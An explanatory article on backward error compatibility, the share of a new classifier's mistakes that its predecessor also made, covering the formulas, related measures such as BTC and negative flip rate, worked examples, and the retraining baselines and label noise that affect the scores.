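# Backward error compatibility: do a new classifier's mistakes overlap the old one's?

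## What backward error compatibility is and where the idea came from

Backward error compatibility (BEC) is the share of a new classifier's mistakes that the classifier it replaces also made. A low score means that most of the new classifier's mistakes are new ones. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, does not show whether mistakes are old or new. The difference matters because the people and programs that act on a classifier's answers are often adapted to its usual mistakes.

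A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. Most classifiers today learn from labelled examples rather than rules that someone wrote down, so nobody can list in advance the inputs they will get wrong. Suppose a mail-sorting office uses a classifier to read the last digit of handwritten postcodes. It gets 90% of them right, and all of its mistakes confuse 1s with 7s. The engineers noticed this, so their sorting program checks every 1 and every 7 against the street name before it routes the letter. In a batch of 1,000 letters, the classifier misreads 100 digits, the street-name check catches 90 of them, and 10 letters go to the wrong place.

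Now the office installs a classifier that is 95% accurate. It misreads 50 digits in the same batch. Twenty of these are the old confusion of 1 and 7, and the check catches 18 of them. The other 30 are 3s that the new classifier reads as 8s. The old classifier never did that, so nobody wrote a check for it, and all 30 letters go to the wrong address. With the two misreadings that the check misses, the office now misdirects 32 letters, up from 10, even though the new classifier makes half as many mistakes as the old one. BEC for this update is 20 out of 50, or 40%.

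The office example is invented, but updates that fix many answers and spoil a few are common. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, used language models as classifiers by having them grade how relevant a passage is to a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3, and compared the grades with human ones. When they moved from version 3.1 of Google's Gemini Flash Lite to version 3.5 and kept the prompt the same, exact agreement with the human grades rose from 46.8% to 54.1% on one test collection and from 58.8% to 62.0% on another. But the newer version got wrong 5.7% of the instances that the older one had graded correctly. Developers seldom look for such errors. They still judge each release of a leading language model almost entirely by its average accuracy, according to Sheng and Lu (2026) in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level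 LLM Regression under Version Updates*. One of their examples is a quiz question about the loudest animal on Earth. Qwen2.5 chose the blue whale, which is correct according to the answer key, and its successor Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

### Four things that can happen to a test item

Finding out which answers an update fixed and which it broke requires running both models on the same examples with known correct answers. The examples should come from a held-out test set, meaning data that neither model was trained on, since a model can do well on its training examples by memorising them. Google's machine-learning course recommends such a set for any model because success on different examples is stronger evidence that the model works well than success on the training examples.

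The old model is the classifier in use before the update, and the new model is the one that someone proposes to put in its place. The reason for the change may be more training data or a better algorithm, or the developer may simply have trained the same design again. Each test item then lands in one of four cells. Here they are with the sorting office's numbers, treating the 1,000 letters as the test set:

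| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | Both right: 870 | New error: 30 |
| **Old model wrong** | Fixed error: 80 | Shared error: 20 |

BEC uses only the right-hand column. It divides the shared errors by all the errors of the new model:

$$\text{BEC} = \frac{\text{shared errors}}{\text{shared errors} + \text{new errors}} = \frac{20}{20+30} = 40\%$$

An older companion score, backward trust compatibility (BTC), uses only the top row. It is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right:

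$$\text{BTC} = \frac{\text{both right}}{\text{both right} + \text{new errors}} = \frac{870}{870+30} = 96.7\%$$

The 30 new errors are about 3% of the 900 answers that the old model got right, but 60% of the 50 that the new model gets wrong. After the update, someone who had relied on the old model's correct answers would still get nearly all of them, but most of the remaining mistakes would be ones the old model didn't make, so having prepared for the old mistakes wouldn't help with them.

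Much of the literature uses other names for the same cells. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), a work on image classification, calls a new error a "negative flip", and *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) pairs it with the "positive flip", which is a fixed error. Some authors say "regression", the software industry's word for a decline after an update, which is unrelated to regression in statistics. The negative flip rate (NFR) is the number of new errors divided by all test items, here 3%, though Sheng and Lu divide by the old model's correct answers, which gives 3.3%. "Backward compatible" also has a second meaning in machine learning. Some systems store images or documents as lists of numbers, called embeddings, and search by comparing them. *RAGFlip* (2026) recounts how Shen and colleagues trained new embedding models in 2020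 whose numbers stay comparable with the old ones, so that nobody has to recompute the stored collection. This kind of compatibility concerns the format of the embeddings, and an update can have it and still introduce any number of new errors.

A pipeline is a chain of components in which each one's output is the next one's input. A downstream component is any rule, program, model or person that acts on the classifier's output. Compensation is whatever a downstream component does, by design or by learning, to offset the old model's errors, such as the street-name check in the sorting office.

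### From software updates to people who take advice

Software engineers have worried about updates for much longer than machine-learning researchers have. They call an update backward compatible if whatever worked with the old version still works with the new one. This requires preserving more than the behaviour developers promised, because users also come to depend on behaviour that nobody promised. Engineers at Google call this Hyrum's Law: once an interface has enough users, some user will depend on each of its observable behaviours.

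Some of that behaviour is wrong, and programmers call preserving it bug compatibility. For example, the spreadsheet program Lotus 1-2-3 treated 1900 as a leap year, and Excel copied the mistake so that users could move worksheets between the two programs. Microsoft's support page *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year* explains why the company has never corrected it. A correction would shift almost every date in existing worksheets by one day. Leaving the mistake in place gives wrong weekdays only for dates before March 1900, which few people use.

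The aim for a classifier is milder. Any mistakes the new model makes should be ones users already know, but old mistakes aren't worth preserving for their own sake. This aim is also harder to achieve. Excel's engineers could leave one behaviour unchanged, whereas a classifier's behaviour comes from training, and the usual training objective depends only on the true label and the model's confidence. Because the objective doesn't include the previous version, a retrained model may make quite different mistakes.

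That last point comes from Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), who applied the engineers' idea to people who take advice from a classifier in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, the short workshop version of a paper for AAAI, a large artificial-intelligence conference, that year. Their example is a doctor who uses a model to predict which patients will soon be back in hospital after discharge. The model is 95% accurate, and after a year with it the doctor has learned that its advice on elderly patients is safe to follow. The developer then ships a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and keeps trusting its advice on them. In *Creating better AI partners* (2019), a Microsoft Research blog post, the team criticised developers for deciding on updates by the model's performance alone, rather than by how well the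 person and the model do together. They also had some evidence from a game played by paid online workers, whose scores fell after a more accurate but incompatible update.

Bansal and colleagues gave two definitions of a compatible update. The first depends on one user's mental model, which is that person's sense of which inputs the classifier handles well. An update is locally compatible with that mental model if the new model is right on every input where the user trusts the classifier and the old model was right. A new error doesn't count against the update if the user would have double-checked that input anyway. A developer with thousands of users can't track what each of them trusts, so the second definition leaves the user out. An update is globally compatible if the new model is right wherever the old one was. The new-error cell in the four-cell table is then empty, and the update is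 safe for every possible user. Hardly any real update achieves this, so they proposed measuring how close an update comes by the fraction of the old model's correct answers that the new model preserves. This score is now called BTC.

The workshop paper gives BTC as 0 when all the new model's errors are new, which is wrong by its own formula. If all 50 of the new digit reader's mistakes fell on digits that the old one had read correctly, BTC would be 850 out of 900, or 94%. It would be 0 only if the new model failed on every item that the old one got right, as *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (2023) correctly states. BEC, introduced a year after the workshop paper, does fall to 0 when all the errors are new.

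### The second score, and the claim behind it

Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues introduced BEC in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (2020), a Microsoft Research paper for the data-mining conference KDD. Three of its five authors, Besmira Nushi, Ece Kamar and Eric Horvitz, had also worked on the 2019 paper. The team kept the earlier score, named it BTC, and added BEC because BTC becomes less informative when the new model is very good.

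For example, one of their own models, a small neural network for reading handwritten digits, reached 99.4% accuracy on a held-out set of 12,000, which leaves about 72 mistakes. Suppose the old model had read 97% of the same digits correctly, or 11,640 of them. If all 72 mistakes fell on those digits, BEC would be 0, but BTC would still be 99.4%, and anyone looking only at BTC would conclude that the update had disturbed almost nothing. A nearly perfect model makes too few mistakes to lower BTC much, wherever they fall. The paper's experiments partly support this. When Srivastava and colleagues deliberately mislabelled part of the new training data, BEC fell markedly but BTC fell only a little. They attribute BTC's smaller fall for digits than for a harder task, recognising objects in photographs, to the new digit model's very high accuracy.

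Making only 72 mistakes in 12,000 may be acceptable, but BEC doesn't reflect how few mistakes a model makes. A new model that made a single mistake, on an item the old model had got right, would also score 0. Srivastava and colleagues therefore recommend that developers look at both BTC and BEC alongside accuracy. Microsoft later described both scores in the *Project Overview* for Backward Compatibility ML, an open-source library. The two scores have not been adopted equally. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021) presents both as key measures, but *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (2023) describes BTC as the primary one in the literature. *Backward Compatibility in Tree-Based Explanations and Enhanced CART Algorithm* (2026) introduces BTC as "backward compatibility" and BEC as an alternative that looks at incorrect predictions.

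The 2020 paper also took a wider view of what an update might harm. The 2019 work had considered a person with a mental model, but the 2020 paper included any component of a pipeline, such as a fraud filter that works on the output of a program for reading receipts. The argument for BEC depends on this wider view. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that downstream components may have learned to suppress the old model's errors, or may contain them with hand-written rules and error handling, and that new errors could do damage because these defences don't cover them. They also grant that poor compatibility on a test set need not cause harm in practice, since the affected items may rarely turn up in use.

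Whether the argument holds for a given system depends heavily on how that system compensates for errors. If the sorting office's program had no check, every misread digit would send a letter astray, and the update would cut the number of stray letters from 100 to 50. If the program caught nine in ten misreadings of every digit, the number would fall from 10 to 5. BEC is 40% in both of these cases and in a third, where the program checks only 1s and 7s. The update does harm only in that third case, raising the number of stray letters from 10 to 32.

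## Computing the score and reading it correctly

Computing BEC requires only the four counts from running both models on a labelled test set. BEC is undefined if the new model makes no errors on that set, because the formula divides by the new model's number of errors.

Each model has to run as it does in real use, with its own prompt, image size and cut-off for a positive answer. A language model that picks its words partly at random can also change an answer without any update. Sheng and Lu avoided this by having each model always choose the most likely next word. They also left out answers that reached the length limit, because an unfinished solution counts as wrong even if the work so far was correct.

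For a full example, take an update that Yan and colleagues tested. They replaced an image classifier called ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 and ran both on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories. Their results are percentages, which correspond to these counts on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images:

| | ResNet-50 right | ResNet-50 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **ResNet-18 right** | Both right: 32,435 | New error: 2,445 |
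| **ResNet-18 wrong** | Fixed error: 4,640 | Shared error: 10,480 |

ResNet-50 makes 10,480 + 2,445 = 12,925 errors in all, so BEC is 10,480 / 12,925, or 81.1%. Roughly one in five of its mistakes are on photographs that ResNet-18 classified correctly. Accuracy still rises by 4.4 percentage points, because ResNet-50 fixes 2,195 more errors than it introduces.

### Other measures built from the same counts

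Several research groups have defined scores of their own for the damage an update does, and most of them turn out to be BEC or BTC in another form. Write $e_{old}$ and $e_{new}$ for the two models' error rates and $a_{old} = 1 - e_{old}$ for the old model's accuracy. Since the new model's errors are either shared or new,

$$\text{BEC} = 1 - \frac{\text{new errors}}{\text{all errors of the new model}} = 1 - \frac{\text{NFR}}{e_{new}}$$

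In *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022), Cai, Mansimov and colleagues use NFR / $e_{new}$ as a score called negative flip impact, which equals 1 − BEC. They measured it on parsers, which work out the grammar of a sentence or the command in a request to a voice assistant, and got values from 10% to 29%, so BEC was between 71% and 90%. Part of that range comes from what they counted as an item. When they replaced one grammar parser with another of a different design, BEC was 88.8% with whole sentences as the items and 74.4% with single words, for the same two models and the same text.

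BTC follows in the same way. The answers that both models get right are the old model's correct answers minus the new errors, so

$$\text{BTC} = 1 - \frac{\text{NFR}}{a_{old}}$$

NFR out of the old model's correct answers, the version that Sheng and Lu use, equals 1 − BTC. It is close to NFR out of all items when the old model is accurate and much higher when the old model is inaccurate. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) updated the small language model Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 and tested both on school maths problems after training them for the task. Phi 1 solved only 3.4% of the problems. The problems that Phi 1 solved and Phi 1.5 got wrong were 2.0% of all problems, but 59% of those that Phi 1 had solved.

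Yan and colleagues wanted a measure that they could compare across datasets of different difficulty, so they divided NFR by the value it would have if the two models erred independently. In that case the new model would fail on the old model's correct answers as often as on anything else, and the expected NFR would be $a_{old} \times e_{new}$. The result is their relative NFR:

$$\text{relative NFR} = \frac{\text{NFR}}{a_{old}\, e_{new}} = \frac{1 - \text{BEC}}{a_{old}}$$

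For the ImageNet update, the measures come out as follows.

| Measure | In terms of BEC or BTC | Value |
|---|---|---|
| BEC | | 81.1% |
| BTC | | 93.0% |
| NFR, out of all items | $(1 - \text{BEC})\, e_{new}$ | 4.9% |
| NFR, out of the old model's correct answers | 1 − BTC | 7.0% |
| Negative flip impact | 1 − BEC | 18.9% |
| Relative NFR | $(1 - \text{BEC}) / a_{old}$ | 27.1% |

Anyone who knows both error rates can convert any of these numbers into the others. If a paper reports NFR and both accuracies, a reader can therefore compute BEC even if the paper never mentions it.

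### The chance level and the limits

If the two models erred independently, the old model would be wrong on items the new model misclassifies as often as on any others. The expected BEC would then be the old model's error rate, $e_{old}$, regardless of the new model's accuracy. This chance level is 10% for the sorting office's update, which scored 40%, and 30.2% for the ImageNet update, which scored 81.1%.

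With a weak old model the chance level is so high that BEC looks excellent for no good reason. In the update from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, BEC is 97.1%. But Phi 1 failed on 96.6% of the problems, so two unrelated models would have scored almost the same. The natural correction is to ask how far BEC has moved from the chance level towards 100%:

$$\frac{\text{BEC} - e_{old}}{1 - e_{old}} = 1 - \text{relative NFR}$$

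This comes to 73% for the ImageNet update and only 16% for Phi. Beating chance is unimpressive, though. Yan and colleagues point out that their relative NFR always stays below 100%, the chance level, which they attribute to the models learning from the same data.

The error rates also set hard limits on BEC. Two models can't share more errors than the more accurate of them makes. And if their error rates add up to more than 100%, some errors must overlap. Dividing these limits on shared errors by $e_{new}$ gives

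$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{e_{old} + e_{new} - 1}{e_{new}}\right) \le \text{BEC} \le \min\left(1,\ \frac{e_{old}}{e_{new}}\right)$$

Bertran, Martinez and colleagues (2021) proved the corresponding limits on NFR and on the smallest possible number of shared errors in *Distributionally Robust Group Backwards Compatibility*. The limits on BEC don't help with ordinary updates, because when both models are decent and the newer one is more accurate, BEC can be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) studied pairs of language models judging the same statements in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They give an example of two models with error rates of 10% and 5%. The models share errors on 0.5% of items if they err independently, and on at most 5%. These correspond to BECs of 10% and 100%.

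The limits do matter in unusual cases. For Phi, BEC would have been at least 95.1% even if the two versions' mistakes had overlapped as little as possible. The upper limit falls below 100% when the new model is less accurate than the old one. This happened when Yan and colleagues replaced a classifier for 500 categories with one for 1,000. On photographs from the original 500 categories, the error rate rose from 19.3% to 23.7%, since the new model had more possible wrong answers. BEC was 66%, and its upper limit was 82%.

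Some papers report the correlation between two models' errors, a number $\rho$ that is 0 for independent errors. From the formula for shared errors that Gorbett and colleagues use, with $a_{new} = 1 - e_{new}$, it follows that

$$\text{BEC} = e_{old} + \rho \sqrt{\frac{e_{old}\, a_{old}\, a_{new}}{e_{new}}}$$

The same correlation can therefore correspond to very different scores. If the old model's error rate is 10% and the correlation is 0.3, BEC is 49% when the new model's error rate is 5% and 73% when it is 2%. Gorbett and colleagues also divide the correlation by the largest value that the error rates allow. If the new model is more accurate and its errors overlap the old model's more than expected by chance, the result equals the corrected BEC above.

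### Error consistency

Psychologists and vision researchers had their own reason to correct for chance. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, wanted to know whether image classifiers fail on the same pictures as people do. (Mostly they didn't, though the classifiers' errors overlapped strongly with one another's.) Their measure, error consistency, starts from the share of items on which two decision makers are either both right or both wrong, $c_{obs}$. Two very accurate models agree in this sense on most items even if they have nothing in common, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected from independent errors:

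$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}, \qquad c_{exp} = a_{old}\, a_{new} + e_{old}\, e_{new}$$

A value of 0 means chance-level overlap, and 1 means the two classifiers fail on exactly the same items. For the ImageNet update, $c_{obs}$ is 85.8% and $c_{exp}$ is 59.5%, which gives a $\kappa$ of 0.65.

The two models disagree on the new errors and the fixed errors, so $\kappa$ is 1 minus the ratio of all these flips to the number expected by chance. The corrected BEC is 1 minus the same ratio for new errors alone. When the two models have equal error rates, there are as many new errors as fixed ones, so the two measures are equal. When the new model is better, they differ because every fixed error lowers $\kappa$. For example, if an update makes no new errors, BEC is 100% whether the error rate falls from 10% to 5% or from 10% to 2%, but $\kappa$ is 0.64 in the first case and 0.31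 in the second. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that $\kappa$ is always 0 when exactly one of the two models is perfect, and warn that a more accurate model may look less similar just because it is more accurate.

That property is reasonable for comparing two visual strategies, where neither is supposed to improve on the other. It is a serious drawback when judging an update, so relative NFR, or BEC alongside its chance level, is the better choice there.

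### Why neither BTC nor BEC is enough by itself

BTC can stay high even when the old model was right on every example the new model gets wrong, as with the nearly perfect digit reader. BTC is then $1 - e_{new}/a_{old}$, where $e_{new}$ is the new model's error rate and $a_{old}$ is the old model's accuracy. If accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, BTC is 1 − 5/90, or 94.4%, while BEC is 0.

BEC, for its part, ignores how many errors there are, so it can rank two updates the wrong way round. Consider an old model that is wrong on 100 of 1,000 items and two possible replacements:

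| | Fixed errors | Shared errors | New errors | BEC | BTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update A | 40 | 60 | 20 | 75% | 97.8% |
| Update B | 90 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 98.9% |
| Copy of the old model | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Update A has the higher BEC, but B makes half as many new errors and a quarter as many errors in all. Correcting for chance still leaves A ahead, at 72% to B's 44%. A downstream component would rarely do better with A unless B's ten new errors were especially harmful. If the component catches nine in ten of the old model's mistakes and none of the new ones, 10 mistakes get through with the old model, 26 with update A and 11 with update B.

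This is because fixing old errors lowers BEC. If the developer of update A fixed 40 more of the 60 shared errors and changed nothing else, BEC would drop from 75% to 50%, although nobody would be worse off. A developer who aimed only for a high BEC would do best to leave every old error unfixed. The copy in the last row has a perfect BEC and, as Yan and colleagues note, a perfect NFR too.

BEC is still useful, but it only measures how many of the remaining errors are of a kind that downstream components have had a chance to adapt to. The expected damage depends on the number of new errors, and whether the update is worth it also depends on the number of fixed ones. The simplest remedy is to publish all four counts. Microsoft's Backward Compatibility ML library comes close by showing BTC, BEC and accuracy side by side, with a diagram of the old-only, shared and new-only errors and a chart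 of the new errors in each category.

### How many errors the score rests on

BEC is a proportion of the new model's errors, so a larger test set makes it more precise only by containing more of those errors. A model that is 99% accurate makes about 100 errors on 10,000 items. If 70 of them are shared with the old model, BEC is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 60% to 78%. On 1,000 items the model would make about 10 errors, and if 7 were shared, the interval would run from 40% to 89%. For the sorting office, where 20 of 50 errors were shared, it runs from 28% to 54%. These are Wilson intervals, a standard method for proportions that also works for small samples. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many errors, and a more accurate model needs more labelled items to produce them.

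Popular benchmarks are often too small to show whether one update causes more new errors than another. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, Sheng and Lu found between 10 and 17 new errors for each update they tested. A count of 10 is compatible with a true average from about 5 to 18, so the difference between 10 and 17 may be entirely due to chance.

The Wilson formula gives an interval for BEC but not for its distance from the chance level, because the chance level is also estimated from the test set. Geirhos and colleagues criticise earlier work on error overlap for overlooking the same point. A bootstrap gives an interval for this distance. The developer draws as many items as the test set contains, at random and with repeats, keeping both models' answers to each item together, and recomputes the score. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval.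 *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) compared methods for medical images and found this version, the percentile bootstrap, the most robust. To compare two candidate updates, the developer can compute both scores on each redrawn set and find the interval for their difference.

Klein and colleagues used the bootstrap to revisit published comparisons between vision models and people, and found that many of the reported differences between models were not statistically significant. In their simulations, the interval for error consistency was still about 0.2 wide with 400 items, which is roughly the gap between humans and machines in the best-known of those comparisons. They also found that the estimates are too low when the models are nearly perfect and there are few items, because some redrawn sets then contain no errors from one of the models, which makes error consistency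 0. BEC is undefined for a redrawn set with no errors from the new model, and having to discard many such sets is a sign that the test set is too small.

An interval of this kind applies to the two models the developer tested, and another training run would produce a different new model. Srivastava and colleagues trained pairs of simple credit-risk models on the same data 25 times, changing only the random settings, and got an average BEC of 78.3% with a spread of 2.15 points.

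### Wrong labels and rare inputs

Srivastava and colleagues assume a clean test set, and BEC depends on that assumption more than accuracy does. Suppose that 100 labels in a set of 10,000 are wrong and that both models give the true answer on all of those items. Those items then count as 100 shared errors that neither model made. If the new model also makes 100 real errors, 40 of them shared, its true BEC is 40%, but its measured BEC is 140 out of 200, or 70%. Its measured accuracy drops only from 99% to 98%. The effect on BEC grows as models improve, because the false errors make up a larger share of the total.

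Wrong labels can also push BEC down. Many organisations save work by having staff correct the old model's suggestions instead of labelling from scratch. When staff miss a mistake, the old model counts as right, and a new model that gives the true answer is counted as making a new error. Rechecking the labels on only the new model's errors, 200 items in the first example, takes little time and removes most of both problems.

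Even with perfect labels, BEC gives every item the same weight, though some mistakes do far more harm than others. Srivastava and colleagues simulated an update to a program that reads single characters. They trained the new model on five times as much data but swapped a quarter of the labels for some look-alike characters, such as the letter o and the digit 0. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, with a BTC of 89% and a BEC of 71%, but accuracy on the digit 0 fell from 89% to 10%. Zero is one of 62 characters in the test, so this drop barely affects any of the averages, but it would ruin a fraud filter that looks for company names spelled with zeros.

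The same can happen to groups of people. Bertran and colleagues trained a model to recognise blond hair in portraits, making sure it did well on the weakest of the groups defined by hair colour and gender. Then they replaced it with a model trained in the ordinary way on more pictures. On average over their runs, the replacement made new errors on 48% of the pictures in the worst-hit group and on almost none in the best-off group.

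Breaking down new errors by category or group is the first safeguard, provided that each group is large enough to measure. Developers who know how much harm different mistakes do can also weight each item by that harm, or by how often such inputs occur in practice, before adding up the shared errors and all the new model's errors. The weighted BEC is then the share of the total weight of the new model's errors that comes from shared errors. It will be much noisier if a few items in the sample have very large weights.

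### Two different wrong answers

BEC counts an error as shared even if the two models predict different wrong labels. Suppose the sorting office's old classifier reads a certain 1 as a 7, and the new one reads it as a 4. The sorting program checks only 1s and 7s against the street name, so it used to catch this error but now misses it. Conversely, if the new classifier reads a 9 as a 7 where the old one was right, that is a new error, but the program catches it because it checks every 7.

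Researchers disagree about whether such changes matter. According to Echterhoff and colleagues, *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* gives a switch from one wrong label to another a cost of zero. They object that users may have found ways to cope with a model's usual wrong answers, and that a different wrong answer upsets these too. Their own measure, which they write as $\text{NFR}_{mc}$, counts every item where the new model is wrong and its answer differs from the old model's. This adds the switches between wrong labels to the new errors. What it leaves out among the new model's errors are the items where both models give the same wrong label, and these are what a stricter version of BEC should count:

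$$\text{same-label BEC} = \frac{\text{items with the same wrong label from both}}{\text{all errors of the new model}} = 1 - \frac{\text{NFR}_{mc}}{e_{new}}$$

With only two categories, each item has just one wrong label, so same-label BEC equals plain BEC. With more categories it is equal or lower, depending on how often two failing models choose the same wrong label. Language models often do. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put multiple-choice questions to 15 models and found that models that failed the same question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In one of the two question sets in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), each question had three wrong options, so two failing models guessing at random would agree a third of the time. Llama 3.2 90B and the model it builds on, Llama 3.1 70B, agreed 97% of the time when both were wrong.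 More accurate models also agreed more. If nine in ten shared errors carry the same label, a BEC of 80% becomes a same-label BEC of 72%, which would seldom change a decision. But these results come from questions with a handful of options, and a classifier with 1,000 categories has many more ways to be wrong.

Which version to use depends on who or what uses the model's output. A rule that checks the output, like the street-name check, still works only if the new model gives the same wrong label, or at least one that triggers the rule. A doctor who distrusts the model's advice on a certain group of patients will double-check it whatever the advice is, so plain BEC is the right measure there.

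Error consistency has the same flaw. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that two models that are always wrong get a perfect score of 1, even if their wrong answers differ. They were studying language models that check other language models, where overlapping errors are a danger. Their replacement, CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), keeps the formula for $\kappa$ but compares the answers themselves, using the probability that each model gives to every option. For each item, it multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products. The sum is the chance that the models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities.

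This separates a near-tie from a real reversal. If one model gives two options 49% and 51% and the other gives them 51% and 49%, their top answers differ, but the agreement is 0.50. If the probabilities are 99% and 1% against 1% and 99%, the agreement is 0.02. But an exact copy of an unsure model scores below 1, because two random draws from the same probabilities can differ. For a classifier that always outputs its top answer, a developer can use the variant that assigns that answer a probability of 1. Like error consistency, this variant's score still falls with every error that the update fixes.

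## How many new errors to expect, and what causes them

A BEC of 80% is hard to judge without knowing the BEC between the old model and a retrained copy of it. Training involves chance, because a model's parameters usually start at random values and the training examples arrive in random order. Repeating the old training recipe on the same data with a different random seed (the number that determines the starting values and the order) produces a model that is about as accurate but fails on partly different items. The BEC between these two models is the retraining baseline, which measures how much the errors overlap when only chance separates the models.

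### The retraining baseline

Even very simple models can differ in which examples they get wrong. Srivastava and colleagues trained pairs of logistic regressions to predict credit risk. A logistic regression adds up weighted facts about an applicant and turns the sum into a probability. They trained both models in a pair on the same 6,000 examples and tested them on another 1,973. Over 25 pairs, accuracy averaged 70.5%, BTC 94.5% and BEC 78.3%, so more than a fifth of the second model's errors were new.

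These averages are inconsistent. At an error rate of 29.5%, a BEC of 78.3% implies that 6.4% of all items were new errors, but a BTC of 94.5% implies 3.9%. That BEC should come with a BTC of 90.9%, and that BTC with a BEC of 86.9%. Averaging over pairs can't explain the gap, since accuracy and both scores varied by only a point or two from pair to pair. At least one of the three published averages must be wrong, and the true baseline BEC for this task is probably between 78% and 87%.

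Either figure is surprising for a logistic regression. Its training objective normally has a single best solution, and two runs that reached it would give the same predictions. Presumably these runs stopped before reaching it. Deep neural networks have many solutions that are about equally good, so longer training doesn't make different runs give the same predictions.

Yan and colleagues compared two copies of the image classifier ResNet-152 that differed only in their starting parameters. Both labelled 78.3% of ImageNet's validation photographs correctly, but they gave different labels to 10.4% of the photographs. If half of these differences were new errors, as Yan and colleagues assume, BEC was 76%. It was higher if both labels were wrong in some of these cases. For the smaller ResNet-18, they counted the new errors directly. These made up 6.44% of all photographs, which gives a BEC of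 78.7%. They also trained pairs of models on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, giving both models the same starting parameters from earlier training on ImageNet. Even so, BEC was only 81.1%.

Results for text are similar. In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) worked with BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text, which developers then train further for a particular task. Changing only the seed of this further training gave BECs of 70% to 79% on four tasks. When Cai and colleagues retrained their grammar parsers, BEC was about 90% when each item was a whole sentence and 80% to 81% when each item was a single word. The table lists these baselines, with the BEC corrected for chance in the last column.

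| Retrained model | Chance level | BEC | Corrected BEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk, logistic regression | 30% | 78–87% | 69–81% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 22% | 76% | 69% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 30% | 79% | 70% |
| iNaturalist | 41% | 81% | 68% |
| Four language tasks, BERT | 9–17% | 70–79% | 65–75% |
| Grammar parsers, whole sentences | 34–36% | 90% | 84–85% |
| Grammar parsers, single words | 8% | 80–81% | 78–80% |

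With retraining alone, roughly 10% to 30% of the new model's errors are new. Developers should still measure the baseline for their own model if they can, using several pairs of old and new copies. Xie and colleagues trained 20 old and 20 new copies of BERT to recognise paraphrases and compared all 400 combinations. The NFR averaged 4.3%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. They measured it on only about 200 items, so the average pair had about nine new errors, and a count that small varies by about three through chance alone.

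A single retraining also reveals only a small share of the items that retraining can turn from right to wrong. Srivastava and colleagues pooled the new errors from more and more pairs of credit-risk models. The pool grew quickly over the first five pairs, then levelled off at about 800 items (40.5% of the test set), six to ten times as many as one retraining produces.

The retraining baseline has been described as an upper bound on compatibility, but real updates can beat it. When Yan and colleagues replaced ResNet-18 with ResNet-50, new errors occurred on 4.9% of all photographs, compared with 6.4% when they retrained ResNet-18. With DenseNet-161, a larger network of a different design, the figure was 4.0%. Comparing the negative flip rate (NFR) with its baseline is safer than comparing only backward error compatibility (BEC), since fixing old errors lowers BEC.

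### When the training data change

Real updates usually change the training data. Researchers have long measured the resulting instability as prediction churn, the share of items whose predicted class differs between two models. With two classes, every changed prediction either introduces an error or fixes one, so half of the churn between equally accurate models is new errors.

Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, measured churn on nine two-class datasets about molecules and materials. For each dataset they trained ten small neural networks, each on examples drawn at random, with repeats, from the original training set. On average, two networks differed in accuracy by only 1.3 to 4.2 points, depending on the dataset, but disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the test items. Halving the churn and dividing by the error rate gives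 BECs between 61% and 74%, mostly below the baselines in the table. This is a severe test, though, because two training sets made this way share only about 40% of the original examples, and an ordinary data refresh replaces much less.

Churn falls slowly as the training set grows. On one dataset, it was 18.2% with 200 training molecules, 14.9% with 800 and 16.1% with all 968.

If the developer keeps the old examples and adds clean new ones, the share of errors that are new is about the same as for retraining. Yan and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier on half of the pictures in each category and replaced it with one trained on all of them, which gave a BEC of 83%. Cai and colleagues tested models that interpret requests to a voice assistant. When they went from four fifths of the training data to all of it, BEC was 79% for a smaller model and 80% for a larger one.

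### Noisy additions

Many teams enlarge a small, carefully checked training set with cheaper data from the web. To imitate this, Srivastava and colleagues trained an old model on clean data and a new model on five to ten times as much data, with faults deliberately added to one or two categories. They used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. They started the new model from the old one's parameters because this improved both accuracy and compatibility.

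In the first experiment, some of the labels were swapped between 0s and 6s, and between cars and trucks. With 30% of these labels wrong, the new model was still more accurate than the old one, both overall and on the affected categories, but backward error compatibility (BEC) had already fallen clearly. Accuracy on the affected categories started to drop only when more than 40% of these labels were wrong. A developer monitoring accuracy by category would have noticed the problem later than one monitoring BEC.

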